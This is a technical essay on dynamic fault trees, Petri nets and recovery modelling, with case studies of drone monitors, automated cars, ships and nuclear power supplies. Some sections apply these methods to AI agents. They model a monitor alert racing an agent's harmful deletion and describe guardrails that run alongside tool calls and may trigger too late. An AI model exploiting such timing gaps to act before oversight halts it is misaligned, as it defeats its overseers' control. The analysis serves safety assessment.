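Junges and colleagues express all five sets of rules with a Petri net, a diagram of places and transitions. Places are drawn as circles and can hold tokens. A transition can fire when its input places hold enough tokens. When it fires, it removes tokens from those places and puts tokens in its output places. An inhibitor arc from a place to a transition blocks the transition while that place holds a token.

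A generalized stochastic Petri net has two kinds of transition. A timed transition fires after a random delay and represents the failure of a part. An immediate transition fires without delay and represents a failure passing through a gate. If several immediate transitions could fire, the one with the highest priority fires first.

For the small tree, the net has a "failed" place for each of A, B, X and Z, and one more place for "Z can never fail". Timed transitions put tokens in the places for A and B. The net also needs four immediate transitions:

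1. If A has failed, X fails.
2. If B has failed, X fails.
3. If B has failed and X has not, Z can never fail.
4. If X and B have both failed, and Z can still fail, Z fails.

Each of these returns the tokens it takes, because a failed part stays failed and may affect several gates.

If B fails first, its place receives a token, and transitions 2 and 3 could both fire. If transition 2 has the higher priority, X fails. The failure of X blocks transition 3 and allows transition 4, so Z fails. This is the bottom-up reading, and it gives 0.3935. Giving transition 3 the higher priority would produce 0.0175.

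If the two transitions have equal priority, they conflict. The analyst can put them in one group and give each a weight, so that chance decides between them. With equal weights, Z fails in half the cases in which B fails first, for a total probability of 0.0175 + 0.3760/2 = 0.205. Or the analyst can put them in separate groups, which leaves the choice open and gives a probability range from 0.0175 to 0.3935.

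In each case the places, transitions and arcs stay the same, and only the priorities and the grouping change. Junges and colleagues build larger nets by joining small templates, one for each gate. In their largest test, they converted a tree with 69 basic events into a net with 376 places in less than a second. A net's size grows in proportion to the tree's, but the number of states the net can reach may grow exponentially.

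The priorities can also expose a tree that contradicts itself. In one example, Z fails only if A fails strictly before B, and Z's failure makes B fail at once. If A fails, Z fails and so does B. But if A and B count as failing at the same time, Z should not have failed and B should still be working. Under the 2018 proposal, no assignment of priorities satisfies all the rules for this tree, so Junges and colleagues reject it as badly formed.

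### When an alert and a harmful action share a step

With constant failure rates, two independent parts have zero probability of failing at exactly the same moment, so ties in a hardware tree come from one event causing several failures. Unrelated events can also tie in the record of an AI agent's run, because the record may count time in steps that can each contain several events. If a harmful action and an unrelated alert each have a 0.2 chance of occurring at every step, they first occur in the same step with probability 0.04/0.36, or about 11%.

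Common agent software allows such ties. Anthropic's model Claude can request several tool calls in one turn, such as saving a copy of a folder and deleting the original. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* says developers can run the calls at the same time or one after another, but advises that calls with side effects may be better run in sequence. If the copy and the deletion run together, a log of the model's requests doesn't show whether the copy finished before the deletion began.

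OpenAI's agent software includes guardrails, checks that can halt a run. By default, a guardrail on the user's input starts alongside the model and its tool calls. OpenAI warns that tools may run before the guardrail triggers. Developers can instead make the check finish before the model starts.

In a made-up example, an agent sets out to delete a folder it should keep, and a monitor can raise an alert that stops it. The folder is lost if the deletion happens before the alert or without one. A priority-OR gate with the deletion as its left input and the alert as its right input fails under the same conditions. As with the priority-AND gate, only the inclusive version fails if both inputs happen at the same time.

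Suppose there are 1,000 such runs. In 600 of them the alert comes in an earlier step and prevents the deletion, in 300 the log puts both events in the same step, and in 100 the alert comes later or never. From the same log, the estimated chance of losing the folder is 40% with the inclusive gate, which treats every tie as a loss, and 10% with the exclusive gate, which treats none as a loss. Settling ties at random gives 25% on average.

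To choose between these figures, the analyst has to find out what happens within a step. If the software holds every tool call until the monitor has checked it, the alert comes first in all 300 ties and the right answer is 10%. If the tool call and the check run at once, either can finish first. Suppose the deletion takes 2 seconds on average and the alert 1 second, and each has a constant rate. The alert then comes first in 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of the ties, and the agent deletes the folder in 200 of the 1,000 runs, or 20%.

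If the monitor reacts to the deletion request itself, the example resembles the small tree, because one event reaches the gate by two routes. In software, however, developers can often choose the order. OpenAI recommends the blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and lets developers pause a sensitive tool call until a person approves it. Either setting fixes an order that analysts can then build into the tree, although the pause adds the time a person takes to answer.

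### What a stated rule settles

One could reply that the ambiguity disappears once the analyst states the rules. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) states them in a form that a theorem prover can check. It defines OR and priority-AND gates by failure times, as Porotsky's simulation does. Under its definition, a priority-AND gate can fail only if its left input fails before its right input or at the same time.

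In the small tree, X fails as soon as either A or B fails, so it never fails later than B. Z therefore always fails when B does, and the only possible answer is 0.3935. Replacing "no later" with "earlier" changes the answer to 0.0175, which is also the only one possible.

The reply is correct about the diagram, but a clear rule can still be wrong for the system. If a power surge destroys NASA's switch and main supply together, the standby can't take over, so the gate should accept ties. For the agent whose tool calls wait for the monitor, a gate that counts ties as losses would be wrong. An analyst who publishes a result therefore needs to document:

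- whether each priority gate accepts ties, and why that suits the system;
- the order in which failures propagate, and when functional dependencies take effect;
- when a standby is claimed, and what happens if two gates need it at once;
- whether the program settles ties at random or leaves them open, with the full range of results if it leaves them open;
- the program and its version;
- for an agent, what counts as a step, which clock supplies the timestamps, and the order of events within a step.

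The program should also be tested on a few small trees with known answers, because its code may not follow its stated rules. Junges and colleagues found that an algorithm supposed to match Galileo's rules gave different results on some trees in which a gate triggers a functional dependency.

These differences remained in 2026. Besides warning of dialects, *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* leaves functional dependencies and spare gates out of its toolchain because their meaning "remain[s] controversial" when a tree combines safety and security. It also relies on how a result changes over time rather than on its absolute value.

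That may not help, because the readings are not all wrong by the same factor and can also disagree about changes. If A's failure rate in the small tree doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the result under Storm's rules stays at 0.3935, because Z fails whenever B does. Under DFTCalc's rules, the result nearly doubles, from 0.0175 to 0.0339.

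## A drone swarm with a safety monitor, and studies of cars, ships and robots

For a small system, an engineer can avoid the ambiguities of dynamic gates by writing the Markov chain directly, which makes every state and transition explicit. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-state chain to work out how good a drone's safety monitor has to be.

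The drones carry out search and rescue over sparsely populated land, out of the operator's sight. Planning software on each drone works with the software on the others to divide up the search area. The software's behavior is too unpredictable to certify, so the design puts a safety monitor on separate hardware between the planner and the flight controls. The monitor limits the drone's speed if a motor doesn't turn at the commanded speed, makes the drone land if satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, and sends it back to base if the radio link drops. Nobody has yet built or flown this design.

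The study takes its safety targets from civil aviation. A collision involving several drones must happen less than 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour, and an uncontrolled crash of one drone less than 10⁻⁷ times. The Markov chain models the single-drone crash.

### Three states and one formula

The drone starts in the nominal state, with everything working. If a hardware fault occurs and the monitor contains it, the drone moves to the degraded state, in which it still flies under control. If the monitor misses the fault, the drone moves to the hazardous state, an uncontrolled crash.

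Monitor coverage, C, is the share of faults that the monitor catches. If the flight computer fails at rate λ, faults lead to the degraded state at rate λC and to a crash at rate λ(1 − C). The monitor's own hardware fails at rate μ, so

hazard rate ≈ λ(1 − C) + μ.

Giacomossi and colleagues set λ at 10⁻⁴ and μ at 10⁻⁸ per hour. To stay below 10⁻⁷, the first term must be less than 9 × 10⁻⁸, which means that coverage must exceed 0.9991. The required coverage depends heavily on the flight computer:

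| Flight computer failures per hour | Required coverage | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.99991 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9991 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.991 | 9 in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.91 | 9 in 100 |

### What the chain adds to a static tree

A static fault tree can include coverage, although Giacomossi and colleagues say they chose a Markov chain because, unlike a static tree, it explicitly captures the design's dependence on coverage. In the static tree, an AND gate joins "the flight computer fails" and "the monitor misses the fault", and an OR gate adds "the monitor's hardware fails". For a one-hour flight, this tree gives practically the same number as the formula.

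The chain's main advantage is that it includes a degraded state, where a second failure can still bring the drone down with a probability that depends on how long it keeps flying. The study's diagram includes this transition, but its formula omits it on the grounds that a degraded drone returns to base within 10 minutes. The chance of a second failure in that time is 10⁻⁴ × 1/6 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The study describes this figure, 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, as below the hazardous threshold of 10⁻⁷ per hour, although it is 170 times as large. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the figure is the probability of a second failure given a first one, while the threshold is an hourly rate. Multiplying the probability by the rate of first failures gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, less than 2% of the threshold, so second failures can safely be left out.

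That changes if the drone stays in the air. In the study's walkthrough of a motor fault, the damaged drone becomes a radio relay for the others. If it did this for an hour, second failures would add 10⁻⁸ per hour, as much as the monitor's hardware does. If the first fault also made a second ten times as likely, for example because the remaining motors had to work harder, second failures would add 10⁻⁷ per hour, equal to the whole target. The degraded state is meant to capture this kind of compounding failure, but the formula doesn't include it.

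### One number for coverage

Coverage, which the formula treats as a fixed number, is an average over many kinds of fault. Suppose a monitor catches every ordinary fault and half of the subtle ones. If 1 fault in 1,000 is subtle, coverage is 0.9995 and the hazard rate is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the target. If 1 in 100 is subtle, the same monitor's coverage falls to 0.995 and the hazard rate rises to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, five times the target.

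This also makes coverage hard to test. Giacomossi and colleagues say verifying it would require injecting faults. To show with 95% confidence that coverage exceeds 0.9991, engineers would need to inject about 3,300 faults with no misses. Even then, the result would apply to real flights only if the injected faults occurred in the same proportions as real ones. Ghadhab and colleagues also give each safety mechanism in their car a fixed coverage, though they vary it to see how the results change.

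Average coverage has another drawback for AI agents, whose errors differ greatly in how much harm they do. A monitor could catch 99.9% of an agent's errors and still miss the only one that deletes a customer's data. Analysts would need a separate coverage figure and target for each kind of harm.

Several other assumptions make the drone look safer than it may be:

- The rate λ includes only the flight computer, while the fault in the walkthrough is in a motor. If each of six motors also failed at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the required coverage would rise to 0.99987.
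- The monitor and the computers it watches fail independently. The study acknowledges that they might share a power line or a clock. If 1 flight computer fault in 1,000 also disabled the monitor, those faults alone would reach 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- The monitor acts in time. The design allows 100 milliseconds to detect and contain a fault. The study's formula for how long a drone with a severe motor fault stays recoverable gives √(2 × 0.524/120) = 0.093 seconds with its example figures, so a response that took the full 100 milliseconds would be slightly late.

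The study also applies the 0.9991 to the planning software, whose corrupted flight paths could make drones collide. It concludes that the monitor keeps this risk below 10⁻⁷ per hour. However, the study's target for collisions is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and it gives no rate for the planner's errors. If the planner produced one dangerous path every 1,000 hours, the monitor would miss 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 900 times the target, and the drones' collision avoidance would have to handle those. There is also little reason to expect a monitor to catch bad plans, the main concern for an AI agent, as reliably as it catches broken hardware.

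### A car with weak brakes

The drone's chain has no place for speed or distance. Hejase, Kurt and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures*, include both by connecting a Markov model to a driving simulator. An automated car travels at up to 15 meters per second toward a stationary car. A minor brake fault leaves it with 50% of the braking that the controller asks for, and a major fault leaves it with 25%. The method has four steps:

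1. Divide the car's possible situations into cells. The study uses 5 speed ranges, 150 stretches of road and 3 brake states, for a total of 2,250 cells.
2. Take several starting points in each cell and simulate two thirds of a second of driving from each. The share of points that end up in another cell is the probability of moving there.
3. Multiply this by the probability that the brakes change state during the same step.
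4. Start from the collision and trace the possible sequences backward, dropping any whose probability falls below a cutoff.

A dynamic event tree also consists of timed sequences from a simulator, but it grows forward from a starting event. Working backward from the accident saves effort if only a few of the possible sequences lead to it.

The car was first set to brake gently 20 meters from the obstacle and hard at 10 meters. According to the study, these distances were enough when the brakes worked, but a brake fault led to a collision. Hejase and colleagues then raised the distances to 30 and 15 meters and searched again, going back two seconds from the collision. They found no sequence above the cutoff of 10⁻⁸.

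The controller worked as designed in both versions, so the search found a weakness in the design. A fault tree of the braking system alone would list the same brake faults whether the car started braking at 20 meters or 30.

The probabilities are less convincing. Hejase and colleagues give each brake fault a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour but seem to use this number as the probability per step. A step lasts two thirds of a second, so the correct figure is 5,400 times smaller, about 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With that figure, every sequence that includes a new brake fault would have fallen below the cutoff in the first search, and they would have had no reason to change the braking distances.

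The short search also leaves out the period when most faults would occur. The faults are permanent, so a brake that fails in the morning is still weak in the afternoon. If nobody checks the brakes for 100 hours, the probability that a minor fault has occurred is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The probability that one occurs in the last two seconds before the obstacle is only about 10⁻¹⁰.

For a car with an old fault, the longer braking distances may not be enough. At half strength, the gentle and hard braking slow the car by 1.47 and 3.92 meters per second squared, each over 15 meters. From a steady 15 meters per second, the square of its speed on reaching the stationary car would be 15² − 2 × 15 × (1.47 + 3.92) ≈ 63, so it would hit that car at about 8 meters per second. The fix therefore seems to work only if the car has already slowed down.

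The method also needs much more computation as situations get more detailed. The simulator tracks six quantities, but four of them, such as sideways speed, have only one range each in the study. Ten ranges for each quantity would produce 3 million cells. Hejase and colleagues expect similar trouble with groups of vehicles and suggest larger cells, or a separate analysis for each phase of a drive. An AI agent's situation includes everything it has read and written so far, which is much harder to divide into cells than speed and position.

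### Ships with standby generators

Ships carry a lot of standby machinery, so they suit dynamic fault trees well. Pugliese, Prescott and Andrews, in *Dynamic And Dependent Fault Tree Analysis Of Shipping System*, model a ship with two pairs of generators. One generator in each pair runs while the other stands by, and each pair also backs up the other. Their method divides the tree much as Basgöze and colleagues' method does, but can also use Petri nets for the dependent parts. The extended abstract describes the model but gives no failure probabilities.

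Daya and Lazakis (2024), in *Systems Reliability and Data Driven Analysis for Marine Machinery Maintenance Planning*, built dynamic fault trees for the four diesel generators of a Nigerian Navy patrol vessel, with more than 290 basic events per generator. They took the failure rates from about six years of the ship's maintenance records. Turbochargers, for example, failed 8 to 12 times per 10,000 hours. They used the trees to identify 19 parts, including the freshwater pump and the heat exchanger tubes, as especially critical on all four generators.

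The study then used the trees' results to estimate that each generator was available 47% to 53% of the time. These estimates are doubtful because the inputs seem to be the probabilities that a fault occurs at some point, not the share of time a generator is out of service. A generator that often breaks down but takes only an hour to fix is still available most of the time.

The records also contained little about human factors or the quality of spare parts, so the trees don't include them. Daya and Lazakis (2023), in an earlier paper on the same generators, *Developing an advanced reliability analysis framework for marine systems operations and maintenance*, argue that dynamic fault trees can't adequately handle human error, maintenance delays or causes that disable several subsystems at once. They therefore surveyed about 20 naval engineers, gave more weight to the experienced ones, and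 combined the answers with the tree's results in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events change one another's probabilities.

*Reliability study of Alternative Fuels used for a ferry's plant efficiency* (Lazakis and Kourakos, 2023) shows how easily a dynamic tree can go wrong. The study models the hybrid ferry MV *Catriona*, with failure rates for its three diesel generators taken from a handbook of offshore equipment. The first results looked unrealistic, so Lazakis and Kourakos changed gates and rearranged the tree until the results seemed plausible.

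Even then, the cylinder system had a 14.8% chance of lasting five years without failing in the first generator, about 99% in the second and 5.3% in the third. The second and third generators had the same parts and share of running time. Lazakis and Kourakos suggest that the second generator's place in the tree caused the difference, and they based that generator's inspection plan on the other two. A tree adjusted in this way can't provide much evidence against its builders' existing beliefs.

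### A robot that can only run out of battery

*Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019) describes a probabilistic model of a drone that inspects wind turbines. The model is written for a program similar to Storm and is not a dynamic fault tree. After each inspection, the drone continues or flies back to recharge, depending on its remaining charge. The model can therefore represent both a problem that builds up over a mission and a recovery that may come too late. It has about 100,000 states, even though the only failure it includes is an empty battery. It sets the failure probability of each of the drone's actions to zero.

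### Which failures have real rates

| System | Failures included | Source of the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | Flight computer faults that the monitor misses; monitor hardware faults | Estimates and design targets |
| Automated car | Minor and major brake faults | A value in line with published component rates |
| Patrol vessel | Faults in generator parts | The ship's own maintenance records |
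| Ferry | Faults in generator and battery parts | Mainly an offshore equipment handbook |
| Inspection drone | Empty battery | A battery model, with other failures set to zero |

Of the five models, only the patrol vessel's uses failure rates from the machines it represents. This was possible because the vessel's parts failed often. A turbocharger that fails once every 1,000 hours leaves a useful record within a few years, while a drone that met its crash-rate target would average more than 10 million flight hours per crash. None of the five models has a measured rate for mistakes by software or people.

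An AI agent's everyday errors are common enough to count, like the turbocharger's faults and unlike the drone's crashes. But the patrol vessel kept the same four generators for six years, while a developer may replace an agent's model within months, and the old model's error rate may not apply to the new one.

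## Emergency power for a plant: repair, recovery time and rival models

In most of the dynamic fault trees described so far, a failed part stays failed, even though a ship's crew, for example, can repair a broken generator. That simplification suits a short mission but not a nuclear plant, which needs electricity for cooling at all times and whose staff repair most faults long before the next one occurs. In *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems*, Bouissou (2017), who works for the French electricity company EDF, turned the emergency power supply of a French plant into a public test case for risk analysis programs. The layout is real, but the failure and repair rates are invented, with realistic orders of magnitude, because the true ones are confidential.

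### The sources and their order

The unwanted event is a loss of power on both of two bus bars, the conductors that feed the safety equipment. Either one is enough. Four kinds of supply stand behind them, in this order:

1. The plant's own generating unit and the outside grid normally share one transformer. If the grid fails, the plant tries to switch to house load mode, in which the unit turns down its output and feeds only the plant.
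2. A second transformer can bring in power from the grid by another line.
3. Each bus bar has its own diesel generator.
4. A combustion turbine can feed one of the two bus bars as a last resort.

Circuit breakers make these switches automatically, and each refuses to open or close 2 times in 10,000. House load mode fails to start in 20% of attempts. The main failures during operation are:

| Failure | Rate per hour | Average repair time |
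|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10⁻⁵ | 10 hours |
| Short circuit on one line | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 hours |
| Both lines, extreme weather | 10⁻⁶ | 200 hours |
| House load mode | 0.1 | 20 hours, after the grid is back |
| One diesel generator, minor fault | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10 hours |
| One diesel generator, major fault | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 hours |
| Both diesel generators, shared cause | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 400 hours |
| Combustion turbine | 10⁻³ | 200 hours |

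The most probable route to a blackout starts with extreme weather, even though that is the rarest event in this table. The plant switches to house load, which soon fails. Both diesel generators start, but a shared fault stops them, and then the turbine fails too.

Each later step is a race against repair. If a failure at rate λ competes with a repair at rate μ, the failure comes first with probability λ/(λ + μ). A rough calculation for 10,000 hours, about a year, goes as follows:

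- Weather cuts both lines: 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 = 0.01.
- House load starts, then fails before the lines return: 0.8 × 0.1/0.105 = 0.76.
- A shared fault stops the diesel generators before the lines return: 0.00005/0.00505 = 0.0099.
- The turbine fails before the lines or the diesel generators return: 0.001/0.0085 = 0.12.

The product is about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A grid failure is ten times as common as the weather event, but it lasts 10 hours on average instead of 200. That makes the diesel step 20 times less likely and the turbine step 12 times less likely. Long outages therefore account for most of the result even though they are rare.

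### A Markov chain at each leaf

Bouissou models this system as a Boolean logic driven Markov process, or BDMP. It looks like a fault tree, but each basic event, or leaf, is a small Markov chain that can include repair. Each leaf is in either required or standby mode, depending on the state of the rest of the tree.

Arrows called triggers set the mode. The University of Twente's *BDMP Input Format* illustrates them with a smaller power supply, which has a first line, a second line and a diesel generator. An AND gate joins "first line lost" and "all backups lost", and a trigger runs from the first event to the second. When the first line fails, the trigger switches the second line from standby to required. The second line's breakers must then close, and any of them may fail to close. If the second line also fails, another trigger starts the diesel generator. When a crew repairs the first line,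 the first trigger turns off and the backups return to standby.

The automated car's fault tree needed a spare gate to start the fallback path and a separate activation dependency to start the path's computer. A trigger replaces both by starting a whole branch of the tree, and it switches the branch off again after a repair.

Leaves come in several types. One can fail only when required, like a cold spare. Another has a lower failure rate in standby, like a warm spare. A third has a fixed probability of failing when activated, like a diesel generator that won't start. According to *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), users can also define a leaf as a Petri net. The paper describes leaves for an attacker's steps as well as for broken parts.

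Some features of the plant are hard to represent in a Markov chain. For example, the batteries that power the breakers last exactly one hour, but a single transition with a constant rate would often drain them within minutes. Bouissou instead used two transitions in a row, each taking half an hour on average. This is still a crude approximation, since the modelled batteries run out within the first half hour 26% of the time. It made no visible difference to the result because the batteries have little effect on it.

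Nobody can restore house load mode until the grid is back, so Bouissou assigned both repairs to one imaginary repairman, who always starts with the grid because it always fails first.

### How much repair matters

A small example shows how the programs calculate the effect of repair. A main part has two cold standbys. Each part fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour in use and is repaired at a rate of 0.1 per hour (illustrative rates). After the main part fails, the probability that the first standby fails before the main part is repaired is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. The probability that the second standby then fails before either repair finishes is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.005. Each failure of the main part therefore has a probability of about 0.00005 of leading to a system failure. The main part fails about ten times in 10,000 hours, so the probability of a system failure in that time is about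 0.0005. Without repair, the probability that all three parts fail in that time would be 0.997.

EDF's program Figseq does the same for the whole plant. It finds the total rate Λ at which the plant leaves its perfect state, and the probability ε that it then reaches a blackout before returning to that state. The probability of a blackout by time t is then at most 1 − e^(−Λεt). The bound is close to the true value if repairs are much faster than failures.

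Bouissou, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs*, ran several programs on the benchmark. The model has 81 leaves and about 2⁸¹ (2.4 × 10²⁴) states, too many to build the whole chain. Figseq instead followed the most probable sequences of events, and in about three minutes it estimated a blackout probability of 3.84 × 10⁻⁵ over 10,000 hours. A simulation of 20 million runs took 82 minutes and gave (3.80 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵.

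When they removed all repair from the model, the probability rose to 0.36, more than 9,000 times as high. They also compared the version without repair with a static tree that ignores the order of failures:

| Operating time | Correct order, no repair | Static tree, no repair | Static tree too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0079 | 0.027 | 3.5 |
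| 10,000 hours | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

The most important cut sets have four or five failures. Five failures can come in 120 orders, but only two of those are possible in the typical blackout, because each source starts only after the one before it has failed. The error from ignoring order is smaller than the factor of 60 these counts suggest, probably because house load mode fails so quickly that its place in the order hardly matters. Over a year without repair, almost everything has time to fail in any order, and the static tree is only 13% too high. Adding gates for order but leaving out repair would therefore correct only the smaller error.

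A faster method treats each cut set as one initiating failure followed by the loss of all barriers. It accounts for repair but not for the order in which the barriers fail. It took one second and gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁴, 3.5 times Figseq's figure. On a similar model of a data center's power supply, which has no house load mode, its result was 3% too high.

Bouissou and colleagues then increased the repair rate after the weather event tenfold. Figseq's estimate fell to 3.85 × 10⁻⁶, almost exactly a tenth of its earlier value. The result of the rough calculation above falls by a factor of about 90, because faster repair shortens the time available for three successive failures. Most of the remaining risk then comes from other routes to a blackout, which the change doesn't affect.

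### Dynamic fault trees and Petri nets as rivals

Without repair, a BDMP is close to a dynamic fault tree. Bouissou and colleagues used nine rules to translate the benchmark into a dynamic fault tree and solved it with Storm, the model checker from the car study. Storm needed only 16,386 states and 10 to 17 seconds. They report that Storm's results always lay within Figseq's bounds, but in their table the result for 100 hours is slightly above the upper bound. The two programs never differ by more than about 1.4%, so the translation seems very close, if not exact.

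Storm could not solve dynamic fault trees with repair at the time. RWTH Aachen University's *Paper at PRDC 2021* announced Khan and Katoen's later translation of BDMPs with repair into dynamic fault trees with repair. Fault trees can therefore represent repair, even though the usual gates and programs did not support it.

Repair introduces new ambiguities. A failed priority-AND gate could recover when its first input is repaired, when its second is, when either is, or only when both are. The University of Twente's format supports all four versions. Khan (2022), in *Boolean-logic driven Markov processes*, found that although EDF had long used BDMPs, nobody had adequately documented what they mean, and that EDF's two programs gave only approximate results. The thesis provides two formal definitions, one based on Petri nets, and a program for more exact calculations.

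A Petri net, in which tokens move between places as events occur, can represent repair directly. A single token can stand for the only repair crew, so that two repairs can't run at the same time. An analyst who simulates the net can also use fixed delays and any distribution of repair times. But Schilling (2015) argues in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation into the State Space* that Markov chains and Petri nets are harder to read, maintain and extend than fault trees because their structure doesn't follow that of the system. Schilling wrote the thesis while working on functional safety at BMW and was proposing a rival method that uses neither.

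BDMPs keep the shape of a fault tree, which is their main advantage over a hand-drawn Petri net. All three can still produce too many states to handle. By 2020, Figseq had processed BDMPs with up to about 300 basic events, while commercial programs for static trees handle tens of thousands. Storm is open source, but the University of Twente describes KB3, EDF's program for drawing BDMPs, as neither open source nor publicly available.

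For an AI agent with a few tools, a monitor and a person on call, a BDMP would be a natural choice if the backups start in a fixed order. If several incidents need the same person at once, a Petri net would probably be simpler.

### Combining a nonrecovery curve with failure times

Full plant assessments are too large for these models, so analysts often calculate recovery separately and combine the result with a static tree. They use a nonrecovery curve, which gives the probability that a lost function has not been restored after a given time. The NRC used such curves for offsite power in risk models of 103 US plants. Its handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), still includes industry-wide curves.

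Suppose a plant loses the grid at time 0 and runs on one diesel generator, which fails at 0.01 per hour. The grid returns at a rate of 0.2 per hour, and a battery can power the plant for four hours after the generator fails. All three numbers are illustrative. If the generator fails at time u, the plant loses all power only if the grid is still down at u + 4. The nonrecovery curve is e^(−0.2t), so the probability is

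∫₀^∞ 0.01e^(−0.01u) × e^(−0.2(u+4)) du = 0.01/0.21 × e^(−0.8) = 0.021.

The first factor, 0.01/0.21, is the chance that the generator fails before the grid returns. The second is the chance that the grid then stays down for another four hours.

An analyst who ignored recovery and calculated the probability that the generator fails within 24 hours would get 1 − e^(−0.24) = 0.21, ten times as much. A common shortcut is to multiply that figure by the probability that the grid is still down after four hours. The result, 0.096, is still more than four times too high, because if the generator fails at hour 10, the grid has 14 hours in total to return, not four.

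The generator failure rate is deliberately high. In one plant model, the NRC used a failure probability of 0.0038 for a diesel generator's first hour and 0.001 per hour after that, or about 0.027 over 24 hours.

With several generators, the plant loses power when the last one fails, and a crew may already be repairing the first. Rodi (2012), in *Algorithms for Incorporation of Dynamic Recovery in Estimating Frequency of Critical Station Blackout*, calculated this for a Texas plant with three. For two generators that fail at times u and v, let m be the later of the two and c the battery time. The method adds up, over every possible u and v, the probability density of those failure times multiplied by

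N(m + c) × R(m + c − u) × R(m + c − v),

where N is the nonrecovery curve for the grid and R is the one for a generator. With the illustrative rates, two generators without repair give 0.0019. If repairs take ten hours on average, this falls to 0.0006. A shared fault that stopped both at a rate of 0.0005 per hour, a twentieth of the rate for one generator, would add another 0.0005 and nearly double the risk.

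Rodi found that including recovery of the grid and the generators reduced the Texas plant's estimated blackout probability by about 88%. Older methods included less recovery. One assumed that nobody starts repairing any generator until all of them have failed, which gives 0.0009 instead of 0.0006 in the illustrative case.

### What real outages look like

The constant grid recovery rate is the weakest assumption in the simple calculation. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) fits nonrecovery curves to 85 outages at US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2023. It uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the recovery time follows a bell curve. The last row of the table shows the illustrative rate of 0.2 per hour for comparison.

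| Cause | Outages | Median, hours | Mean, hours | Still out after 4 hours | Still out after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 17 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Switchyard | 32 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Inside the plant | 16 | 1.7 | 18.6 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Weather | 20 | 6.2 | 44.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Constant rate of 0.2 | – | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

With a constant recovery rate, an outage that has lasted a day is as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun. In practice, outages that last a day tend to be severe. On the weather curve, an outage that has lasted 4 hours has a 24% chance of ending within the next 4 hours, while one that has lasted 20 hours has an 11% chance.

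In the example with one generator, counting generator failures in the first 24 hours, the risk is 0.013 with the curve for grid outages and 0.074 with the curve for weather outages, compared with 0.021 with a constant recovery rate. The choice of curve could also change a decision. Doubling the battery time to eight hours would cut the risk by 55% with the constant rate but by only about 15% with the weather curve, in which case the money might be better spent on a second generator.

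The curves are uncertain. The one for weather is based on 20 outages in 27 years, and its standard error implies that the true median could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6 to 15 hours. Johnson and Ma started from 1997 because the data from 2009 onward didn't fit a lognormal distribution, so the shape they had chosen partly determined which outages they counted. Between the 2018 edition and this one, the average for outages that began inside the plant rose from 4.5 to 18.6 hours, while the median rose only from 0.9 to 1.7. Johnson and Ma also found that outages had become longer overall, so older records may make recovery look faster than it now is. There were no outages in 2022 or 2023, so those years added no recovery times.

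Johnson and Ma define recovery time as the time until staff could have restored offsite power to a safety bus bar, which may be earlier than when they actually restored it. The calculation therefore assumes that the operators are ready to use the grid as soon as it is available.

The multiplication also assumes that whatever cut the power has no effect on the generators or the repair crews. A storm or flood can affect all three. From 2009 to 2023, six incidents each hit more than one reactor at the same site, and they accounted for 13 of the 43 outages, counting each reactor separately. In such incidents, two reactors may need the same crew or spare part. Rodi notes that analysts usually consider only the first 24 hours because they expect workers to bring in a replacement by then. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut off road access, and help could not arrive in time.

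Separate curves for each cause solve part of this problem. But if a flood disables the generators and also blocks the road, the analyst needs the probability of a long outage given that the generators have failed. That probability may be much higher than the average for all weather outages.

### Drawing a curve for an AI service

Suppose a company releases a faulty update to an AI service that edits customers' files. To draw nonrecovery curves for such failures, an analyst would need at least four timestamps from each past incident: when the harmful behavior began, when someone detected it, when the company finished rolling back to an earlier version, and when it finished restoring the damaged files. Rolling back stops new damage but doesn't repair files already damaged, so rollback and restoration need separate curves.

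Recovery time for an AI failure must be measured from when the harm starts. The standard definition of repair time in nuclear risk assessment starts when someone identifies the failure, which is reasonable for a power cut because operators notice it at once. But an AI service can corrupt files for days while every server appears healthy, and a recovery curve that started at detection would leave out those days.

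Even if detection and rollback each have a constant rate, the two steps combined do not. If each takes an hour on average, the chance that the faulty version is still running after 30 minutes is e^(−0.5)(1 + 0.5) = 0.91. A single constant rate with the same two-hour average would give 0.78. The difference is largest early on, when a fast agent may do most of its damage.

Like the plant's battery, backups may give the service a limited time to recover. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, customers can get their files back only if someone notices the corruption before the last clean copy expires. If detection takes 10 days on average and occurs at a constant rate, the chance of missing that deadline is e^(−3), or about 5%. The chance could be considerably higher if detection times have a long tail, as the durations of power outages do.

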